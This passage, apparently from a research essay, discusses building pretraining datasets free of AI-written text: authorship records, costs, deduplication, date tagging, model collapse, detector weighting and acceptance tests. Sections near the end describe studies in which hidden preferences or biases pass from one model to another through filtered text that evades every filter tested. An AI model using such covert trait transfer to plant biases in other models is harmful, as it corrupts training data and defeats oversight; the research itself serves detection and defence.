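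In a follow-up by the same group and others, about 30% of workers used a model when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to, or making it harder by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half, which still leaves some model-assisted text in the dataset. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants surveyed on an online research platform said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. People may under-report this, so the true share could be higher.

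### Recording how a text came about

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) recommends preserving evidence while a text is being written instead of reconstructing its history from the style afterwards. It lists draft histories, notes, authenticated workspaces and supervised writing among the options, and warns that all are imperfect. The main ones differ in what they can rule out:

| Evidence | What it adds | What can still get through |
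|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A named person's claim about the text, and a way to tell whether the text has changed since | A false or incomplete claim |
| Draft history | Signs that the text grew and changed over time | AI text that the writer added and reworked bit by bit |
| Recorded typing | The time and place of every insertion and deletion | Text copied by hand from another screen |
| Supervised session | A witness to the writing | Habits that the writer has picked up from chatbots |

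A signed statement is the easiest record of human authorship to produce, but a valid signature doesn't make the statement true. Signed statements are most useful when the signer would lose something by lying, such as a contract or a professional reputation. Records of human authorship can't show that a text is uninfluenced by AI.

To build the AITDNA corpus, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change. Participants worked in sessions of about 90 minutes, in person or online, with a researcher giving instructions. They wrote one text without AI and then three with a randomly assigned model, which could continue the text or revise a passage on request. The editor also saved the prompts and the model's replies. From this record, Dycke and colleagues could label each token as human, AI or a mixture.

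Dycke and colleagues collected 452 texts and kept 362. Their main filter removed any text into which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters from outside the editor. The pasted text might be a quotation or the writer's own notes, and they call the rule overly selective. The fifth of texts removed is therefore a poor estimate of cheating, but anyone who copies the method should plan for a similar loss.

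Of the texts kept, 95 came from the session without AI. In an average text across the whole corpus, the models produced about 51% of the tokens, and the wording switched between human and AI about 23 times, and few texts split neatly into a human part and a machine part.

The record lets a builder apply whichever definition of human text they need. Dycke and colleagues scored detectors on several definitions using F1, which combines the share of AI text caught with the share of flags that are correct. When a document counted as AI if a model had produced at least half of its tokens, GPTZero scored 0.91 and Pangram 0.93, while flagging every document would have scored 0.74. When the definition counted only AI sentences that answered the writing task or supplied a main idea, the scores fell to 0.45 and 0.44. This second definition roughly tests whether a person composed the text. The detectors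 had no access to the prompts, which were the best evidence of who had the ideas.

### Cost and volume

Records like these are expensive compared with web text. *CoAuthor*, an earlier collection of recorded human–AI writing, cost about $3,613 for 1,445 texts, or $2.50 each, according to *Frankentext* (2025). AITDNA's sessions took about 22 minutes per text, or 28 minutes for each text kept after filtering. If I assume a wage of $15 an hour, labour alone comes to about $7 per kept text.

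| | Recorded writing | Screened web text |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per text kept | $2.50 to $7 | About 3 cents |
| Cost per billion tokens | $5 million to $11 million | Roughly $50,000 |
| Amount available | 95 human-only texts in AITDNA | Hundreds of millions of pages per crawl |

The web column uses the commercial price that Jabarian and Imas reported, adds the cost of scoring pages that the builder then discards, and assumes texts of about 600 tokens. The price is low, but the evidence of human authorship is weaker because some of the kept pages will still be AI text.

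At these prices, nobody will pretrain a large model on recorded writing. Even a supplement equal to 1% of Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens would cost about $600 million to $1.6 billion. It would also shift the imitation target towards a narrow group, since people who write essays to order in a 90-minute session don't write as they would to a friend or a customer.

Verified text is affordable for checking a detector, though. It can show directly whether false-positive rates measured on old web pages still hold for today's writers. AITDNA's 95 human-only texts are too few for this, because even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. If it flagged none of 600 texts, that upper limit would fall to 0.5%, and the 600 texts would cost about $4,200 in wages. A builder would want the writers to produce the kinds of text that the crawl contains,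 such as product descriptions and local news.

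## Combining old and new text, and testing the result

A builder with a dated archive and a way of judging newer text still has to decide what goes into the final set. Take the archive that ends in 2021, with about 9 trillion tokens, and suppose that later crawls could add 4.7 trillion more, of which 35% to 50% is AI text. The builder has four main options:

- **Archive only.** Nothing from after the cutoff goes in.
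- **Archive plus screened text.** The builder runs new pages through a detector and adds those that pass.
- **Archive plus verified writing.** The builder adds only new text that comes with a record of human authorship.
- **Everything, with tags.** The builder keeps all the text, labels each document with its date and source, and later prompts the model for text with an old date.

The table assumes open Pangram's error rates for the screening (72% sensitivity and 4.5% false positives) and the same speed as in the web study.

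| Design | AI share overall | AI share on recent subjects | Knowledge after 2021 | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive only | Probably 0.1% or less | No such text | None | Checking the dates |
| Archive plus screened text | 4% to 6% | 14% to 23% | Broad | About a month of detector time on a hundred set-ups |
| Archive plus verified writing | About the same as the archive | Low | Very thin | $5 million to $11 million per billion tokens |
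| Everything, with tags | 12% to 17% | 35% to 50% | Broadest | Keeping the tags accurate |

A billion tokens of verified writing would be about 0.01% of the data, so I'd spend that money on testing instead. Builders who need recent knowledge should probably add screened text, but mostly from cleaner sources such as university and government sites. The same detector would leave about 2% AI text there. Tags take little storage, so any of these designs can include them.

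### Keep the oldest copy

Removing duplicates across old and new crawls can lose the early copies that a pre-2022 archive depends on. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a 15-trillion-token dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first removed near-duplicates (documents at least 75% similar), working from the newest snapshot back to the oldest. This deleted as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, because similar pages appeared in later ones.

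Deduplicating from newest to oldest is the wrong order for a human-only dataset, because it would discard a 2019 capture and keep a 2024 version that a chatbot had lightly rewritten. Working from oldest to newest keeps the earlier copy, whose date is evidence that a person wrote it. Penedo and colleagues eventually deduplicated each snapshot separately, which worked better for them, but in a human-only dataset this would leave the rewritten page beside the original. A builder who does the same should still check new pages against the archive and drop any close match.

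### Tagging every document

Tagging follows a proposal by Hubinger and colleagues to insert a block of metadata into each training document. The block would contain an opening marker, the document's URL and date in random order, and a closing marker. It would go at a random point in the text, so the model would learn both to continue a text given its metadata and to guess the metadata from the text.

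They wanted to be able to ask for an article from a reliable site on a future date. Someone who wants human text would ask for a date before the cutoff instead. If the tags are accurate, the imitation target for a 2019 tag contains only as much AI text as the 2019 captures do, however much there is in the rest of the data.

Wrong tags undo this. If a share *e* of the documents with old tags are really newer, and a share *q* of those are AI text, then

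AI share under an old tag = *e* × *q*

If 1% of the tags are wrong and half of the mislabelled documents were written by AI, 0.5% of the tagged documents are AI text. That share rises to about 20% for a prompt that calls for a standard that AI texts meet 50 times as often as human ones. It can be higher still for recent subjects. If someone combines a 2019 tag with a prompt about Finland joining NATO in 2023, the only training documents that fit both are mislabelled. If half of those are AI text, half of the target is too.

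If every tag is right, no training document fits that prompt, so the model has to extrapolate. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone asks a model about a past that its later training data contradict. The model might treat the request as a counterfactual, but it might also conclude that the text is fiction or that an AI has manipulated the evidence. A model prompted with a tag could also infer that the tag is wrong. So I wouldn't count on tags to make a model write like a person from 2021 who knows about 2026.

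Hubinger and colleagues recommend using only genuine metadata in training, and committing to this as visibly as possible so that the model is less likely to treat metadata as false. They think false metadata in a prompt should still be fine, as long as the model has learned to predict its training data rather than similar-looking text in general.

They didn't test tagging, but they did ask text-davinci-002, a model trained without tags, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022. However, it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a story dated July about snow in New York. A model can evidently react to a date without using it sensibly, though training with tags might improve that.

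The capture date is the safe choice for the date tag. A URL is a weaker label because one site can publish both human and AI text, so it makes sense to also record the detector score and any evidence of authorship. Whoever runs the finished model has to add the old date to every prompt, because without a tag the model draws on the whole mixture.

### Model collapse and what old data prevents

Most training experiments on stray AI text have been about model collapse. In the standard set-up, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, each model trains on text written by the previous one. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output has very little variety.

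Sampling alone can cause some of this. Suppose a phrase appears in one in 10,000 human texts, and a model that uses it equally often writes 10,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case the successor has no example to learn from.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They cut Wikipedia articles into passages of 512 tokens, gave the model the first half of each passage, and had it write the second half. They started each new round from the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the continuations from the previous round.

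The damage depended heavily on the sampling method. After nine rounds with no human continuations, GPT-2's perplexity on human test text doubled from 29.3 to 58.6 under pure sampling, which draws each word according to the model's probabilities. SmolLM2's rose only from 13.4 to 14.8 with the same method, but reached 23.7 at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that favours likely words.

Including human text in the training data prevents most of this degradation. When human text made up a third of the data, GPT-2's perplexity under pure sampling rose only to 31.8, even without filtering.

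Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that collapse is much milder if each round adds to the earlier data, including the original human text, instead of replacing it. Drayson and colleagues found little difference between using AI text from all the earlier rounds and using only the latest round's. The two results may not conflict, because Drayson's team limited the size of the training set, whereas Gerstgrasser's team trained on all the accumulated data.

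### Weighting text by a detector's score

Drayson and colleagues then tested whether a detector could limit the damage when nobody knows which texts are human. They trained one on MAGE, a benchmark with text from 27 language models. The detector's AUROC was 0.986 on text similar to its training data and 0.943 on GPT-4 text from unfamiliar subject areas.

Instead of discarding texts above a threshold, they drew the training set at random and gave each text a weight. If *d* is the detector's probability that AI wrote the text, the weight is proportional to

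(1 − *d*)^7.5

A text with *d* = 0.1 is therefore over 80 times as likely to be drawn as one with *d* = 0.5. The draw was 1.5 times the size of the original pool and could include the same text up to ten times.

The table compares the final models with ones trained on the whole pool. The first figure in each cell is the change in perplexity, where lower is better. The second is the change in MAUVE, a measure of how closely a model's texts as a group resemble human ones, where higher is better.

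| Model and sampling method | One-third human, latest AI text only | One-third human, AI text from all rounds | Half human, latest AI text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest words | −7.28% / +0.46% | −5.94% / +3.99% | −4.45% / +1.36% |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | −7.41% / +74.06% | −6.54% / +16.38% | −25.65% / +16.42% |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest words | −3.56% / +2.29% | −3.50% / −0.71% | −2.52% / +6.03% |
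| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | −3.06% / −13.09% | −2.37% / +13.72% | −1.49% / −10.49% |

Perplexity improved in all twelve settings, usually by between 1.5% and 7.5%. I put little weight on the 25.65% improvement in one setting, because the share of words the model predicted correctly there rose by only 0.96%, the smallest gain of any GPT-2 setting. Something unusual probably affected the unfiltered model's perplexity.

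The MAUVE results are noisier. With SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9, the texts became 10.49% less like human text in one setting and 13.72% more like it in another. Some of that is chance, because two SmolLM2 models trained only on the human text, which should have been equivalent, scored 88.3 and 93.1. A fall of 10% is about twice that gap, so it could be real, but one run isn't enough to be sure.

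The experiment also used small models that had already been pretrained, and fine-tuned them only on Wikipedia. It shows that a detector's scores can help even when the detector makes mistakes, but not how much they would help in pretraining on the web.

### Better scores don't mean purer data

When human and AI texts were equally common, Drayson and colleagues' method also produced a better predictor of human text than a perfect filter that removed every AI text, even though the method's dataset still contained AI text. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the weighted draw contained more texts than the human set.

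Experiments with deliberately made AI text support the same conclusion. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found that adding AI-rewritten pages to the best human pages raised average benchmark scores by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, with larger gains for larger models. Training on this mixture matched training on twice as much high-quality human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that training on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text can reach the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone.

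In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), training on a mix of human and synthetic text beat training on synthetic text alone for every rewriting prompt tested, mainly because the mix restored ordinary language understanding.

There is also a mathematical reason why perplexity is a poor test of purity. A learner that fits a mixture perfectly gives any human document at least (1 − *c*) times the probability that a human-only learner would give it. That factor applies once to the whole document, so for a document of *L* tokens

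perplexity ≤ human-only perplexity × (1 − *c*)^(−1/*L*)

For documents of 600 tokens, 10% contamination raises perplexity by at most 0.02%, and 50% contamination raises it by about 0.1%. The increases are small because, after a few human-written sentences, the AI part of the mixture has almost no influence on the predictions. But with 50% contamination, the same learner writes like an AI half the time when it starts a text without a prompt. Real learners don't fit their data perfectly, so their perplexity mostly reflects how much useful training the data gave them.

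In 2024, Hugging Face compared models trained on different years' crawls from its FineWeb dataset. A comment in the MetaFilter thread *FineWeb*, started by verylazyminer, appears to quote the project's write-up, in which Hugging Face asked whether the last few crawls performed so well partly because they contained more synthetic text.

Benchmark scores can't settle that question, because crawls differ in many other ways. Penedo and colleagues trained models on two parts of a 2013 crawl, which was too old to contain any chatbot text. The 10% kept after deduplication across all the crawls produced a worse model than the 90% that was removed.

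Filters that raise benchmark scores can even move the training data away from ordinary human writing. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Models trained on it did far better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on FineWeb, but worse at predicting informal text. Perplexity (higher is worse) was 29.9 on Reddit posts, compared with 23.8 for a model trained on FineWeb, and 575 on one set of tweets, compared with 247.

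### Keeping the archive doesn't stop the drift

Old human text can keep a model fluent and varied while the imitation target still moves. Suppose a builder starts with *H* tokens of human text and adds *A* tokens every year, a share *p* of them AI text. After *k* years the contamination is

*c* = *kpA* ÷ (*H* + *kA*)

Suppose a corpus starts with 9 trillion tokens of human text and gains a trillion new tokens a year, half of them AI text. The AI share of the whole corpus, *c*, is then 18% after five years and 26% after ten, and it keeps rising towards 50%. The archive slows the rise, but in the long run *c* approaches the residual AI share of the new text. If the builder can keep that share at 5%, *c* never goes above 5%.

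How far the target has moved also depends on how different AI text is. In terms of total variation distance (TV), the exact relation is

TV(target, human text) = *c* × TV(AI text, human text)

At *c* = 18% and a total variation distance of 0.9 between AI and human text, the target is about 0.16 away from human text. The learner would therefore write some kind of text about 16 percentage points more or less often than people do. The model's perplexity and fluency may not reveal this difference.

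The formula treats the AI text as fixed, but later AI text will come from models that were themselves trained on mixtures. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) studies this situation in theory, with a training set that grows each round by adding data contaminated by the latest model. The goal is a learning algorithm whose error keeps falling each round. The paper's subtitle refers to limitations of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual practice of fitting all the training examples as closely as possible.

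The old data may be enough protection for a builder who wants a capable model, but it isn't enough for one who wants a faithful copy of human writing.

### Traits that pass through filtered text

AI text might also carry preferences that no reader would notice, as in Gisler and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for cats continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model on the result. The second model sometimes acquired the same preference.

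*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* repeated this on models that anyone can download, and found that it works only under narrow conditions:

- **Training method.** The effect was strongest when LoRA added a middling number of new weights. It vanished when fine-tuning changed all the model's weights.
- **Matching prompts.** In one set-up with wolves, the second model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers if the test used the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original 8.9%.
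- **Format.** The effect disappeared when training and testing left out the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat.
- **Model.** It appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

Pretraining changes all the weights, and web pages don't share a set of standing instructions, so I wouldn't expect number lists to pass on traits that way. Some doubt remains because Cloud and colleagues got stronger and more consistent results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method.

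Ordinary prose is a bigger worry because a preference can show in the choice of words and examples. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier work in which a bias passed from one model to another through text, even with every explicit mention of it removed. None of the filters tested in that work caught the bias reliably, even when the people running them knew what to look for.

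Jürß and Liò could often recover the topic of the bias by comparing the meaning of the texts with that of clean reference texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they didn't. A builder who screens the web doesn't know which model wrote a text and has no clean reference texts.

In these experiments, the second model learns from the output of a single biased model. AI text on the web comes from many models, so their individual quirks may partly cancel out, but preferences that all the popular chatbots share would not.

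### Acceptance test: planted documents

Benchmark scores and perplexity are poor measures of purity, so the builder needs to test the finished dataset separately and choose the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

One test is to plant documents of known origin at the very start of the pipeline, before text extraction and deduplication, and count how many reach the final set. The plants should include:

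- chatbot pages from several providers, some of them with false old dates
- human drafts that a chatbot has edited
- recent human texts with recorded authorship, to see how many the pipeline wrongly discards

If none of 300 planted AI pages gets through the filter, the builder can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such pages do. Before training, the builder removes any planted pages that did get through.

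*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of machine-made nonsense in FineWeb. The page came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of such pages. Two Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and a search of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those snapshots found one of them. Its nonsense included a claim about the Red Sox and "the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

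One page in 36 is about 3%, though with so few pages the true rate could be as high as 12%. Fluent chatbot prose probably gets through ordinary quality filters much more often than nonsense does.

Planted AI pages test only the kinds of text that someone thought to plant, so they can miss text from a new model or an unusual prompt. They measure the share of AI pages that get through, so estimating how much of the final data is AI text also requires an estimate of how common it was before filtering. Because they are added at the start of the pipeline, they can't reveal errors in the archive's own records.

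### Acceptance test: comparison with held-out human text

Another test is to examine what a model writes after training on the data. The builder sets aside some human text from before the cutoff, separately for each source, and removes any near-copies of it from the training data. The builder then trains two small models for the same number of steps, one on the archive alone and one on the final mixture. Penedo and colleagues used this kind of comparison to choose their filters. They trained two models per dataset, on different random samples, to reduce the effect of chance. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and usually trained on about 28 billion tokens.

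Each model writes new texts from the titles or first lines of the held-out documents. The prompts have to be short because a long human opening would hide the AI part of the mixture, as it does with perplexity. The builder then compares both sets of output with the real documents, using measures such as MAUVE and word frequencies.

A detector can help here too, if it flags chatbot prose but not text from models that only continue a document. Pangram v3 seems to behave this way, since Dolezal and colleagues found that it didn't detect the older OpenAI models of that kind. Suppose it flags 1% of the archive model's texts and 6% of the mixture model's. If it detects 72% of chatbot-style texts, about 7% of the mixture model's texts would be in that style.

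Both models must use the same sampling settings. In Drayson and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 trained only on human text scored 95 on MAUVE when it drew from the 50 most likely words, but 1 when it always chose the most likely word. A difference in settings could therefore outweigh the effect of any difference between the datasets.

This comparison has three blind spots:

- A model that writes like people in 2026 will differ from text written in 2021 even if its data are pure. To tell the two apart, the builder needs recent text with recorded authorship.
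- AI text in the archive affects both models and possibly the held-out documents, so it doesn't show up as a difference.
- An average over many subjects can hide a few that are mostly AI text, so recent subjects need prompts of their own.

### Acceptance test: asking who wrote a passage

The builder can also show the model a passage and ask who wrote it. The passages should include held-out human texts and known AI texts, and the builder should measure the probability the model assigns to an AI author, not just its most likely answer. This test is best run before any tuning for chat, which can bias the answer.

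The model's answer also depends on where the question is placed, as Hubinger and colleagues' example with GPT-3.5 showed. By asking at both the start and the end of a passage, the builder can separate what the model assumes about such articles in general from what it infers from the wording.

If the training data have metadata tags, the builder can put a tag's opening marker after a passage and read the probabilities the model assigns to each date and site. The builder can check these predictions against the real tags on held-out documents. If the model assigns pre-2022 dates to AI-written passages, some of the tags may be wrong.

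The passages shouldn't come from the model under test. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model that recognises its own writing could treat any continuation as a correct prediction, because whatever it produces is what the passage's author would write next.

The answers are only weak evidence in either direction. Most AI text online has no AI byline, so a model can imitate chatbots fluently and still name a human author. A model trained on an archive with no AI text may sometimes name an AI as the author, because people were writing about AI authors long before ChatGPT.

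The test is also least reliable where predicting an AI author would be most dangerous. A model could predict a human author for a thousand ordinary blog posts and still predict an AI author when someone asks for a solution that no person has found. The builder can include a few prompts of that kind, but no held-out human text exists to compare the results with.
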